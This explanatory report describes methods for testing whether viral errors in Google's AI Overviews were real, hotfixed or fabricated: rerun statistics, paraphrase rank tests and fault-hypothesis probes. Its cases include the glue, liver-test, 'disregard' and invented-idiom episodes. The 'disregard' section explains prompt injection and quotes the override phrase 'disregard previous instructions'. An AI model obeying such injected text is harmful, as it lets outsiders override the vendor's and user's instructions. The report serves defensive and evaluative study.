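The device used for a search, which viral reports rarely mention, affects which sources an overview uses. When Grossman and colleagues compared mobile with desktop searches, the overlap in sources fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Mobile overviews also had slightly more sources, averaging 10.38 compared with 9.42 on desktop. Location mattered much less. Changing it from Newark, New Jersey, to Austin, Texas, lowered the overlap only to 0.64, though a comparison of two American cities is weak evidence about searches from another country.

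A user's account may affect results less than people suspect. The same researchers compared searches from a signed-in Chrome profile with automated ones and found that their sources were about as similar to each other as those from two automated searches. But they used only one author's profile, so the test can't show how results would compare for two people with very different search histories. Common Sense Media tested accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old in more than 2,600 interactions and found no meaningful differences between them, but it compared only minors' accounts.

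A staged rollout, in which some users get a new version first, is harder to study because testers can't choose which version they get, even if they match the device and use a fresh browser profile.

### How coverage of an error changes the answer

An AI search product bases its answers on web pages, and a viral error leads people to publish new pages about it. Before the screenshots spread, there were few serious pages relevant to the query about eating rocks, and according to Google practically no one had searched for it. Within days, news sites had published articles that included the question and the bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Google indexes news quickly, and an article that repeats the wording of a query is a strong match for it. The next person to run the search could therefore get an answer based on entirely different pages, even if nobody at Google had intervened.

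New coverage can correct an answer without any change to the system. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues collected an AI Overview for the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" on the day of the two boxers' match, before it took place. The overview declared Paul the winner. Of its several sources, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said so. Someone who ran the search the next morning would presumably have got an answer based on real reports of the fight, but the system would have been just as prone to treating a satirical post as fact.

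News coverage of an error can also cause it to recur. The glue advice resurfaced in June 2024, based on articles about the original blunder. Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, found the answer by searching for "how much glue to add to pizza" and posted it on Bluesky, and The Verge got the same result. A day later, 9to5Google could not get an overview for that query or similar ones, and suggested that Google had disabled overviews for those searches.

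Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) also reports a failure to bring up an overview, but in this case Google's featured snippet, an older feature that highlights a passage from a web page without generating text, offered "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article. The news coverage was therefore still indexed and ranked highly for the query, so a change on the web is unlikely to have removed the overview. A change by Google is a better explanation, though none of the outlets reported how many times they had tried.

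The wording of the query probably affects whether news coverage leads the AI to correct the error or repeat it. Someone who asks whether glue belongs on pizza will be matched with articles that call the idea absurd. A question about how much glue to add presupposes that some amount is right, and the same articles supply a number. Roytburg compared the result to "Google bombing", a prank of the 2000s in which people linked to a page using chosen words until it became the top result for those words. In the glue case, journalists produced the pages through ordinary reporting, not as a prank.

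This loop could, in principle, make a fabricated error real. If enough articles quoted a fake overview, the system might retrieve them and repeat the quotation. This report documents no such case, but because it could happen, a successful reproduction is better evidence if it was made before the news coverage than after it.

Two measurements suggest how fast the underlying pages can change. Grossman and colleagues found an overlap of 0.66 between simultaneous searches. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, the average overlap was 0.157, or roughly two shared sources out of eight. The studies used different queries, and Xu and colleagues used trending searches, for which new pages appear constantly. But a query that has just gone viral is also a trending search, so a person who reruns it several days later is likely to get an answer built mostly from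 other pages.

### Changes by the vendor

The original query runs cleanly after either a hotfix or a general repair, but only a general repair also corrects the error for people who ask something slightly different. Sometimes the vendor reveals which it made. After the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, an AI Overview identified the aircraft, a Boeing 787, as an Airbus A330. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1097* records that the error varied across search queries. Google told Ars Technica, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, that it had manually removed the response. A tester who ran the query after that would have seen no error, but this would not have shown that the report was false or that the system could no longer confuse the two manufacturers.

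Vendors can also remove a result without targeting the query. Android Authority put the share of Google searches with an AI Overview at about 27% early in the public rollout and 11% by mid-June 2024. If no searches gained overviews in that time, about six in ten of those that had one lost it. Fortune reported a much steeper fall, from 84% to 15%, based on research by the marketing company BrightEdge, though Roytburg notes that Google disputed those numbers as unrepresentative. On either estimate, a viral query had a fair chance of losing its overview in those weeks even if no engineer had looked at it.

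A query's popularity may have a similar effect. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries but for only 8.1% of trending ones. The figure was 4.8% for queries that had begun trending within the previous five days and 12.7% for those that had begun earlier. The researchers suggest that Google may hold back overviews while the facts about an event are unsettled. The trending queries differed from the others in many ways, and they didn't follow individual queries as they became popular, so the study doesn't show that going viral causes a query to lose its overview. If it does, the attention a screenshot attracts could be enough to make the overview disappear.

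### How far a failed reproduction should shift belief

Bayes' theorem can be used to weigh these possibilities. Its odds form multiplies the odds a person held beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. Suppose someone thinks a report is as likely to be genuine as fabricated, and that the error rate was 30% if it is genuine. They run the original query 20 times and never see the error.

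If the screenshot was fabricated, the probability of 20 clean runs is 1. If the report was genuine and nothing has changed, the probability is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0008. On these assumptions, the clean runs count against the report by about 1,250 to 1, which lowers the probability that it is genuine from 50% to less than 0.1%.

Now allow for a hotfix. Let *h* be the probability that, if the report was genuine, the vendor had removed the error from this query before the first run. A hotfix makes clean runs certain, and without one they have the same small probability as before:

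P(all clean | genuine) = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *h* at 80%, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.0008, or just over 0.8. The evidence against the report shrinks to 1.25 to 1, and the probability that it is genuine falls only from 50% to about 44%.

More runs would hardly help. As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1/*h*, which is 1.25 when *h* is 80%. Five clean runs already give a ratio of 1.2, so even 2,000 would add little.

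The example makes several assumptions:

- The 20 runs are independent.
- A hotfix removes the error completely.
- A fabricated error never appears in a real run.
- No web page, device or product version has made a difference.

The last of these favors the tester. Anything that keeps a genuine error from appearing in any of the 20 runs has the same effect as a hotfix, so *h* should also include changes to the web, a different product version and a general repair.

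The 80% figure is only an illustration. Google is known to have removed overviews by hand in 2024 and 2025, but nobody outside the company knows what share of viral errors it handles this way. The next table changes only this assumption.

| Probability of a hotfix, if the report is genuine | Evidence against the report | Probability that it is genuine, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,250 to 1 | 0.08% |
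| 10% | 9.9 to 1 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.25 to 1 | 44% |
| 95% | 1.05 to 1 | 49% |

Even a 10% chance of a hotfix removes most of the evidential value of a failed reproduction. That chance grows with time. It may be quite low in the first hour after a post appears, so a series of clean runs is worth reporting then. The same series is worth very little a week later, after newspapers have published the screenshot.

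The error rate makes a big difference only when a hotfix is unlikely. At an error rate of 5% instead of 30%, 20 clean runs would have counted against the report by 2.8 to 1 with no chance of a hotfix, and by 1.15 to 1 with an 80% chance of one.

### Whether a block shows that the report was genuine

Some people instead treat a missing AI answer as proof that the report was true, because a vendor would have no reason to block a harmless query. The argument has some merit, since a vendor that checks its records and finds the bad answer has a strong reason to act, while one that finds nothing could leave the query alone.

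But a vendor may also have reason to block a query after a fake screenshot spreads. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison says he has heard that language model providers talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. A company with that worry may block the query before finding out whether the image is authentic, since blocking takes very little effort.

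A fake screenshot also leads people to try the query themselves. Google complained in 2024 of "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". Suppose 100,000 people try a query that nobody had been checking before, and it produces a bad answer once in a thousand runs. About 100 of them will see a real error. A cautious vendor would withhold the answer before that happened.

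The strength of a block as evidence therefore depends on how often vendors block queries after genuine reports compared with fabricated ones. If they do so after 80% of genuine reports and 20% of fakes, a block is four times as likely after a genuine report, and someone who thought the report 50% likely to be genuine should raise that to 80%. If they also block queries after 60% of fakes, a block is only 1.3 times as likely after a genuine report, and the probability rises to just 57%. Neither rate is public. In its 2024 post, Google doesn't mention blocking a query because of a fake.

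This reasoning also depends on a confirmed block, which a tester seldom has. Someone who searched for advice about depression in June 2024 and found no overview could have taken its absence as proof either that Google was hiding the Golden Gate Bridge answer or that the answer had never existed. Google's new restrictions on health queries would explain the absence in either case.

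## Testing with reworded versions of the original query

A tester who suspects a hotfix can check for one by asking for the same information in other words. Suppose the original query never produces the reported error in 20 runs, but five paraphrases each produce it in about 40% of their runs. The fault is still there, so the vendor can't have made a general repair, and the screenshot is probably genuine. If the original query also had an error rate of 40%, the chance of 20 runs without the error would be only 0.6<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 27,000. A hotfix aimed at the original wording is the obvious explanation for the difference.

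This inference can still be wrong. The paraphrases may not ask for the same information, and rewording a query can change an AI answer even when the vendor has done nothing.

### Building paraphrases

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) distinguish five ways to reword a request. A tester can swap a synonym ("top" for "best"), recast the sentence as a question or a command, add or drop a modifier such as "modern", tie the request to a country or language, or make it more specific. Only the first two, which they call cosmetic, reliably preserve the request's meaning. The other three usually change it slightly, so they don't produce paraphrases in the sense used here.

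For the searches in this report, cosmetic changes might look like this:

- Synonyms: "cheese won't stay on pizza" for "cheese not sticking to pizza".
- Word order: "pizza cheese not sticking".
- A question instead of keywords: "why does the cheese slide off my pizza?"
- Abbreviations: "LFT" for "liver function test".

The main requirement for a reworded query is that a correct answer to it would also correctly answer the original. "Should I eat rocks?" fails as a paraphrase of "how many rocks should I eat" because it drops the assumption that some number is right, which may be what triggers the error. "Recommended daily intake of rocks" is a better paraphrase because it keeps that assumption.

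A second person who hasn't seen any AI answers can help judge the list of paraphrases. The ordinary search results can also show that a paraphrase has been misunderstood. In Britain, for example, LFT also stands for lateral flow test, the rapid Covid test, so a paraphrase that brings up pages about Covid should come off the list. The tester should make these decisions before looking at the AI answers, because afterwards they may be tempted to find fault with paraphrases that gave inconvenient results.

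### The liver-test searches of January 2026

In January 2026, journalists followed up a documented error in AI Overviews with what amounted to a paraphrase test. British health organisations had set out their concerns about AI Overviews in May 2025 in Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which includes the error as an example from the British Liver Trust, a charity. For the query "What is the normal range for liver blood tests", the overview gave figures that, according to the charity, were accurate only for adult men. The cited sources were American and Indian, and the charity warned that the figures could be out by a factor of up to 10. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reassuring answer could lead them to skip a follow-up appointment.

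The Guardian published similar findings in early January 2026. It described the liver answer as "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). On Sunday 11 January, the newspaper reported that Google had removed the overviews for two queries, the one in the charity's example and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". But Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* reports that searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" could still produce an overview. Google said it was reviewing these new examples, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

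A few hours after the Guardian's article appeared, TechCrunch tried several of the same queries and saw no AI Overviews, although Google still offered to answer the question in AI Mode. For some queries, the top result was the Guardian's article about the removals. Becker's Hospital Review doesn't list the queries that TechCrunch tried. However, Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, first published the next day, says that the "LFT" searches "initially" continued to produce overviews, which suggests that they had since stopped.

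| When, in 2026 | Who searched | The liver questions | The "lft" searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | The Guardian | Misleading overview | Not reported |
| By 11 January | The Guardian | No overview | Overview |
| 11 January, hours later | TechCrunch | No overview | Probably no overview |
| 13 January, morning | Gizmodo | No overview | Not reported |

Google left in place other answers that the Guardian had criticised, including some on cancer and mental health. Its reason, according to Thubron in *Google removes AI answers from some medical searches*, was that these answers linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. At least one other answer seems to have changed without disappearing. The Guardian had found an overview that wrongly presented the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. In Tom's Guide's *'We work to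 make broad improvements'*, a reporter searched for vaginal cancer symptoms and still got an overview, but it made the distinction correctly. Google may have corrected the answer, or the reporter's search may just have generated a different one.

Google would not explain what it had done. "We do not comment on individual removals within Search," a spokesperson said, adding that the company works on broad improvements and acts under its policies where appropriate. Google also said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information in many of them was not inaccurate.

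Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal as "excellent news" but warned that people who asked the question differently might still get a misleading overview. In a statement on 29 January, the trust repeated the warning but said Google had "adjusted" its summaries (British Liver Trust, 2026). Corrected overviews may have returned by then, or the trust may have used a looser word for the removal.

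The Guardian's comparison is good evidence of a narrow hotfix. One of the removed overviews had been on record for at least seven months when it disappeared, shortly after the newspaper criticised it. Xu and colleagues found that Google normally shows overviews for questions far more often than for other queries, but here the two keyword searches had overviews and the two questions did not.

The comparison doesn't reveal how Google's software recognised the blocked queries. A list of two exact queries would produce this result, but so would a rule that matches the word "liver", since neither "lft" search contains it. A search for "liver function test reference range" would have helped distinguish the two. The accounts also don't specify how many other rewordings the Guardian tried, how often it repeated each search, or exactly what the overviews for the "lft" searches contained. Hebditch's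 complaint that these overviews listed tests in bold and left out important warnings suggests that the fault was still there.

TechCrunch's result is harder to interpret. Google may have extended the block to the examples it was reviewing or cut back overviews on the topic more widely, or the reporter may have been searching from another country. Someone who began testing at that point could have found no errors with either the original queries or the paraphrases, and mistaken this for a general fix. A tester who publishes a paraphrase that still triggers the error also reveals it to the vendor.

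### How much answers change with the wording

Jack and colleagues measured how much rewording alone changes an answer. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, equipped with web search, to recommend products and services. They wrote about five variants of each of about 20 basic requests and ran every variant 20 times on three model set-ups, for a total of about 6,000 runs. To measure how much answers vary without rewording, they also ran 50 requests 30 times each on four set-ups within a single day, for another 6,000 runs.

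They then compared the lists of recommended brands using the same overlap measure as the studies of rerun baselines described earlier. The last column below converts this measure into the number of brands two lists of ten would share.

| Comparison | Average overlap | Shared brands out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 | 6.7 to 7.6 |
| Same request, OpenAI against Anthropic | 0.33 | 5.0 |
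| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 4.5 |
| Added constraint | 0.135 | 2.4 |

Cosmetic rewording changed the recommendations about as much as switching to another company's model did. The 95% confidence interval for cosmetic rewording is 0.215 to 0.361, well below the rerun baseline. The interval for added constraints (a country, a language or a more specific request) is 0.098 to 0.175. The researchers think small changes in wording lead the system to retrieve different pages, which change the answer. Setting the models to reason for longer made little difference.

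These figures probably overstate the problem for a factual query. Many brands can be a reasonable answer to "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), but advice to put glue on pizza is wrong no matter how the user words the question. The rerun baseline came from a separate set of requests, which could account for some of the gap. The authors may also have a commercial interest. They work for Unusual, a company concerned with how brands appear in AI answers, and their paper argues that a common method of tracking those appearances is unreliable.

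Still, some sensitivity to wording seems normal. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, tested AI search services with paraphrased queries and report that the services differ significantly in their sensitivity to phrasing. A sensitivity figure for one service is therefore a poor guide to another, and a single paraphrase that produces the error is weak evidence that the vendor has applied a fix to the original query.

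Web pages can also change the answer to one exact wording of a query. According to the Patient Information Forum report, the MS Society, a British multiple sclerosis charity, found an overview that misstated how two forms of the disease are related. The charity got the answer corrected by using a web page to address that specific question. If the correction worked only for that wording, a tester would have seen a correct answer to the original query and wrong answers to paraphrases, as after a hotfix.

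News articles that quote a viral query word for word could have the same effect. Chen and Chen describe an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which adding the query to the start of a document made language models substantially more likely to favour that document's answer. But new pages explain a corrected answer better than a missing one, so they don't easily account for the liver searches, where the whole overview disappeared.

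### The 2022 dispute over GPT-3

In 2022, a changed answer and a reworded question helped convince two academics that OpenAI had made a hotfix, though it probably hadn't. The dispute was about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that did not search the web. That January, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, published some of its sillier answers, including one that said it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. He tried his old questions again on 18 March and got sensible answers. He also asked new ones, such as whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 replied that there was no definitive answer, but the next day it recommended the match.

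In *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters, 2022), Smith concluded that people were correcting the answers by hand. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and he thought they were also correcting its mistakes overnight. As confirmation, he noted that a slightly different question, whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, still got an evasive reply on 19 March.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the claim on his blog in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI then told a reporter from The Register that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith wrote in the comments that he had been mistaken, and Gelman retitled the post and called it misleading.

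Several commenters blamed randomness, but Smith said he had got the same answer repeatedly on each day. Another commenter ran Smith's questions on two versions of GPT-3 and found that the 18 March answers matched the older version and the 19 March answers matched the newer one. Smith had probably changed versions without realising it, although Gelman wrote that it was still not exactly clear what had happened.

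The question about the box was not a good test. It wasn't a paraphrase, because it replaced the bat with an object that can hold matches or serve as fuel. One altered question also could not show how much GPT-3's answers normally varied with the wording.

A commenter in *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, tried a closer rewording. When the commenter repeatedly ran Smith's question about whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk, GPT-3 gave the same firm "no" many times. When the commenter instead asked, "Should I add sour milk to grape juice in order to improve taste?", it replied that this was unnecessary but could make a refreshing drink. The commenter inferred that people had supplied the first answer. This is possible, because OpenAI trained the model partly on human-written answers. But ordinary sensitivity to wording could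 also explain the difference, and one paraphrase isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### A rank test for the original query

With enough paraphrases, a tester can estimate how much the error rate varies between wordings and check whether the original query's rate is unusually low. The test below counts each query as one unit, no matter how many times the tester runs it.

Suppose the tester has *k* paraphrases and runs each of them, and the original, the same number of times. If nothing distinguishes the original from the paraphrases, it is simply one of *k* + 1 wordings, and any of them is equally likely to have the lowest error rate. The original therefore has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1) of coming lowest. More generally, let *b* be the number of paraphrases with an error rate no higher than the original's. The probability that the original would rank at least this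 low is then

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*k* + 1)

Paraphrases that tie with the original count towards *b*, which makes the test cautious.

Researchers conventionally look for a *p* of 0.05 or less. If the original has a lower error rate than every paraphrase, *b* is 0 and *p* reaches 0.05 when *k* + 1 is 20, so the tester needs at least 19 paraphrases. If one paraphrase does as well as the original, the minimum rises to 39.

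Running the original query more times can't make up for having too few paraphrases. With five paraphrases, *p* can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the original produces no errors in 10,000 runs. Those runs would measure the original's error rate very precisely, but they would not show how often other wordings have an equally low rate.

In a hypothetical example of a clear result, a tester runs the original query and 24 paraphrases 20 times each. The original never produces the error, and each paraphrase produces it between 3 and 13 times. No paraphrase has an error count as low as the original's, so *p* is 1/25, or 0.04. A hotfix is a likely reason that the original produces unusually few errors for a query of its kind, though a web page that answers that exact wording could have the same effect.

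Suppose the original is again clean in all 20 runs, but so are five of the 24 paraphrases, while the other 19 produce the error between one and six times each. Then *p* is 6/25, or 0.24. The vendor may have treated the original, but clean wordings are too common for the test to show it. Some of the five may have been clean by chance, since a query with a 10% error rate has a 12% chance of 20 clean runs. With 60 runs, that chance drops to about 0.2%, so extra runs can help break ties, as long as the tester spreads them across all 25 queries.

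The test also requires paraphrases that resemble the original in style. If the original is a string of keywords and every paraphrase is a full question, the original may have the lowest error rate only because Google shows fewer overviews for keyword queries. The paraphrases must also differ from one another, because nineteen versions that differ only in punctuation are almost the same query.

People report a query after it has gone wrong, so the original is not a random choice of wording. Suppose half of the possible wordings have an error rate of 40%, the other half have a rate of 2%, and people use them equally often. About 95% of the errors people see would come from the first half. Without a hotfix, a reported query should therefore usually rank near the top, so the chance of finding it at the bottom is lower than *p*, which makes the test conservative.

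Choosing a query because it failed to reproduce the error has the opposite effect and makes *p* too small. Someone who tries 20 viral queries and applies the test only to those that show no error has selected for low error rates. Discarding the first runs and collecting new ones removes the effect of lucky runs, but some of the chosen wordings may still have a low error rate. The tester should at least disclose how many queries they tried.

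Selecting the paraphrases by their results is worse. A tester who keeps only those that still produce the error will always get *b* = 0 if the original is clean. The Guardian's two "lft" searches may have been picked from a longer list because they still produced the error, and with only two paraphrases *p* could not have been lower than 0.33. That case is persuasive mainly because the overview had been on record for months before it disappeared, and the rank test does not use that history.

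### When a hotfix also covers the paraphrases

A paraphrase test can miss a hotfix that works by meaning. If the vendor blocks every query whose embedding is close enough to the original's, a good paraphrase is likely to be blocked too, because it means the same thing. When neither the original nor any paraphrase reproduces the error, *b* equals *k* and *p* is 1. A general repair or a fabricated report would give the same result, so a *p* of 1 is not evidence that the vendor left the query alone.

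A block may also catch only some of the paraphrases. If it covers 12 of 24, *p* is 13/25, or 0.52, which looks like no effect. Which paraphrases still produce the error may be more informative than *p*. If the 12 closest to the original are clean and the 12 most distant still produce the error, a block with a similarity threshold is a plausible explanation. A tester can measure closeness with a publicly available embedding model, but the vendor may use a different one that ranks the paraphrases differently.

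The best paraphrases for detecting such a block keep the meaning of the original query but share few words with it. Abbreviations and technical terms are useful for this, as "lft" was in the earlier searches. However, "LFT" won't help if the vendor's software treats it as "liver function test".

Some hotfixes cover paraphrases without examining the query. If Google had excluded the Reddit comment behind the glue advice, paraphrases that depended on that comment would no longer have produced the advice, but the system could still have presented another joke as advice. Retraining a model on the right answer to one question could have a similar effect. Another commenter in the *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human* discussion argued that rewording might not be enough to test GPT-3, because the model already handled it very well, and proposed asking a different question that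 required the same knowledge.

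## Testing with different queries that should trigger the same fault

When a hotfix covers every paraphrase of the original query, a tester can try related prompts that make a different request and should fail only if the underlying fault remains. To write one, the tester first has to state what the fault is.

That statement, the fault hypothesis, must be specific enough for the tester to predict which other queries will fail and which won't. If the hypothesis is that the system reads a one-word query as a command, the tester can predict that "stop" and "cancel" will fail and that "umbrella" will bring up a definition. "Google's AI is unreliable" is too vague to support such predictions. The tester writes down the new queries and the predictions, then runs the queries alongside the original. If the original no longer fails but the new queries fail as predicted, the vendor has probably fixed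 only the original query. If none of the queries fail, the vendor may have made a general repair, but a broad block or a wrong hypothesis would give the same result.

### The "disregard" searches of May 2026

On Friday 22 May 2026, three days after Google presented a redesigned search page at its I/O conference, a user on X noticed that searching for "disregard" no longer brought up a definition. Instead, the AI Overview responded like a chatbot that had been given an instruction. In *Google's AI search is so broken*, published by The Verge, Peters (2026) describes getting the reply "No problem at all! How can I help you today?" A colleague's search and a second search by Peters produced the same mistake, worded differently each time.

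Reporters soon tried other words. Peters's colleague got chatbot replies to "ignore" and "skip". MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) adds "stop" and "remember", and Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) adds "start", "finished" and "forget". Android Authority also found that most other words still brought up definitions, but adding "definition" to a failing query didn't seem to help.

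Google said in a statement to several outlets that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would "roll out soon". It told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the changes announced at I/O. Later that day, Peters updated his article to say that Google no longer showed an overview for "disregard" but still gave him broken responses for "ignore" and "skip". By the next morning in India, most users no longer saw the problem, according to Techlusive's *Why Google ‘disregarded’ the word ‘disregard’* (2026).

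| When (US Eastern time) | "Disregard" | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May, earlier in the day | Chatbot reply (Peters) | "Ignore" and "skip" fail |
| 22 May, 3:08 pm | Chatbot reply (Android Authority) | "Remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget" fail |
| 22 May, 3:13 pm | Google's promise of a fix is published | |
| 22 May, apparently after 3:13 pm | No overview, news stories first (Peters) | "Ignore" and "skip" still fail |
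| 23 May, 12:07 am | Dictionary-style results again (Techlusive) | Not reported |

The times are those of publication, and the searches themselves may have been somewhat earlier.

In Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026), a reporter could not trigger the fault on a desktop computer. On the reporter's phone, "disregard" failed but "ignore" and "dismiss" worked. One colleague had the problem on a work account but not a personal one. Another found that "cancel" and "stop" also caused problems in AI Mode, which replied that it had "stopped the current action".

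Several Engadget staff members reproduced the fault in their own searches. In a private browsing window, Google showed them the usual definition once and a chatbot-like overview the next time (Engadget, *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore*, 2026). A private window starts without the user's account or history, so personalisation is unlikely to explain the difference. Randomness or a change of product version between the two searches is a more likely explanation.

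### One blocked word or a fix in stages

Peters's update could mean that Google had suppressed the overview for one word, or that he had seen a wider fix partway through its release.

If Google had been gradually rolling out a general repair, all the words should have changed together for any one user. Peters saw one change and two stay broken. A repair should also have replaced the bad overview with a definition, but he saw no overview at all. Google had also just said its fix was still to come. These details fit Google blocking the overview for the one viral word while its engineers worked on the cause. Techlusive says Google had "reportedly paused" the overview for that search term, but doesn't name a source.

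Chance is another possible explanation, because Peters doesn't say how many times he ran each word. Suppose he ran each of them once and all three had the same error rate, *p*. The probability that "disregard" would come out clean while "ignore" and "skip" failed is then

*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)

The probability of getting Peters's result by chance is largest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/27, or about 15%. That is too high to dismiss chance, especially as the Tom's Guide reporter's phone showed the opposite pattern. If Peters had run each word five times and found the same split every time, the maximum would have been about 1 in 14,000.

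News coverage could also have removed the overview. By that afternoon, the results page for "disregard" began with stories about the bug. Few trending queries had overviews in Grossman and colleagues' data, so the word's sudden popularity might have been enough to remove its overview, while "ignore" and "skip" drew less attention that day.

It still seems most likely that Google first suppressed one word and then made a wider repair, though the evidence for the repair is weaker than the evidence for the suppression. The Mainstream's undated article *Google AI Overviews glitch triggered by words like ‘Disregard’ and ‘Stop’* says that the company had reportedly resolved the problem and that people searching for the affected words were seeing normal results. Liz Reid also said in late June that Google had fixed the bug. Neither account includes a retest of the whole list of words.

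### Which hypothesis fits the words that failed

The first explanations for the bug differed, and the list of failing words helps to choose between them.

Artvoice's *Disregard Just Broke Google Search And Here Is Why It Happened* (2026) suggested that a defense against prompt injection had misfired. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model text such as "disregard previous instructions" to override the vendor's instructions. Developers train models to resist this, and Artvoice thought Google's system had come to treat the word "disregard" as hostile and was refusing to respond.

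According to PPC Land, Reid's explanation was that the system took the word for a command. A broader hypothesis is that the model treated the query as a chat message, whether or not it was a command.

| Query | Misfiring security measure | Read as a command | Read as a chat message | What reporters saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ignore" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Failed |
| "skip", "start" | Works | Fails | Fails | Failed |
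| "finished", "disappointed" | Works | Works | Fails | Failed |
| Most other words | Works | Works | Works | Worked |

"Ignore" is no help in choosing, because all three hypotheses predict that it will fail. "Skip" is more useful. It isn't a typical word in an injection attack, so its failure counts against the security explanation. The friendly tone of the replies also counts against it, since a defence that had blocked a hostile query would be more likely to produce a refusal or nothing. (Artvoice described an empty space where the answer should have been, but most other outlets saw text.)

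The most informative words in the table are "finished", from Android Authority's list, and "disappointed", from Techlusive's. Neither is a command, but people say both in conversation, so they favour the chat-message hypothesis. This evidence is weak because it consists of only two words, tried by different people on an unknown number of runs.

Android Authority also tried "disregard definition", which is not a command and would be an odd thing to write in a chat, so on either reading it should have worked. Perhaps Google's software reduced the query to the word being defined and passed only that to the model. This is a guess, but it would fit Reid's remark that the trouble began when Google extended its definitions to many more words.

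A few weeks later, another set of queries failed in a similar way. A Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting to learn what the phrase implies, and the overview answered that "the feeling is mutual". On 15 June, Mehta reported getting similar replies to that search in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (2026). Other affectionate phrases produced both warm replies and ordinary explanations, and the warm replies were more common for generic phrases than for specific sayings.

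If the chat-message hypothesis is right, this was the same fault as on 22 May, and whatever Google had done about single words was not a general fix. If the command hypothesis is right, it was a different fault, because "you mean a lot to me" isn't an instruction. Mehta took the first view and wrote that a fix was yet to come. Reid said 11 days later that the bug was fixed. Both could be right, depending on what counts as the bug.

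Anyone retesting "disregard" now has a better comparison than reporters had in May. *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November that Google had begun showing the full overview for all definition searches, without a click on "Show more". If dozens of other words bring up a full overview and "disregard" repeatedly doesn't, the block on that word may still be in place even though the bug is gone.

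### Invented idioms

The "disregard" fault affected a limited number of words, so a vendor could have dealt with it by listing them. In April 2025, users found a fault that no such list could cover. The historian Greg Jenner pointed out on Bluesky that anyone could type a random phrase into Google, add "meaning", and get an explanation of the phrase (Android Authority, 2025). The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice".

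On 23 April, Willison tried a phrase he had just made up, "a swan won't prevent a hurricane". The overview called it a saying and said it meant that a person or animal, however well-intentioned, may be unable to stop a large, destructive event.

Every newly invented phrase is a neighbouring prompt. With a thousand choices for each gap, the pattern "a [noun] won't [verb] a [noun]" yields a billion phrases. A vendor can block the badger phrase and any others that appear in the press, but a tester can always make more, and a computer can choose the words at random so that the tester doesn't influence which phrases get tried. No news article has quoted a brand-new phrase, so coverage of the original error can't supply the answer the way it did when the glue advice resurfaced.

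Even one attempt with a new phrase can indicate how common a fault is. If the fault had affected only 5% of invented phrases, Willison would have had a 1 in 20 chance of triggering it on his first try, so his success suggests that it was fairly common.

The explanation of the swan phrase is a sensible reading of the words, and a person might have offered something similar. The mistake was calling the phrase an existing saying. Testers should decide before scoring that an answer counts as an error only if it presents the phrase as established, and not if it says something like "this isn't a known idiom, but it could mean...".

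Suppose that after a reported fix, 60 randomly generated phrases all bring up an overview and none contains the mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, the fault then affects less than 5% of phrases generated from the same patterns, though the result doesn't cover other kinds of phrases. Running the badger phrase 60 times would provide evidence about only that query.

In April 2025, the overviews disappeared instead, and IFLScience reported that Google seemed to have patched the issue temporarily by turning AI Overviews off for that type of search. A rule can recognise far more phrases than a list could contain, perhaps by checking for the word "meaning" after an unfamiliar phrase. With such a rule in place, a tester could try many new idioms and never see the fault, even though the model might be as likely as before to explain a saying that doesn't exist.

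The tester then needs queries that the rule doesn't cover but that should still fail if the fault hypothesis is right. The tester could drop the word "meaning" and ask "why do people say that a swan won't prevent a hurricane?", or ask who first said the phrase. If these queries produce an invented history, Google has blocked only the usual form of the question. The tester can also try real idioms. If "a stitch in time saves nine meaning" used to bring up a correct overview and no longer does, the rule is blocking correct answers as well as false ones.

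### Three measures from model editing

A query like the one about the stitch in time is a harmless control because it resembles the original query but never triggered the fault. A careful fix should not change its answer. Researchers who edit facts inside language models use similar controls, and their method of scoring edits is useful here.

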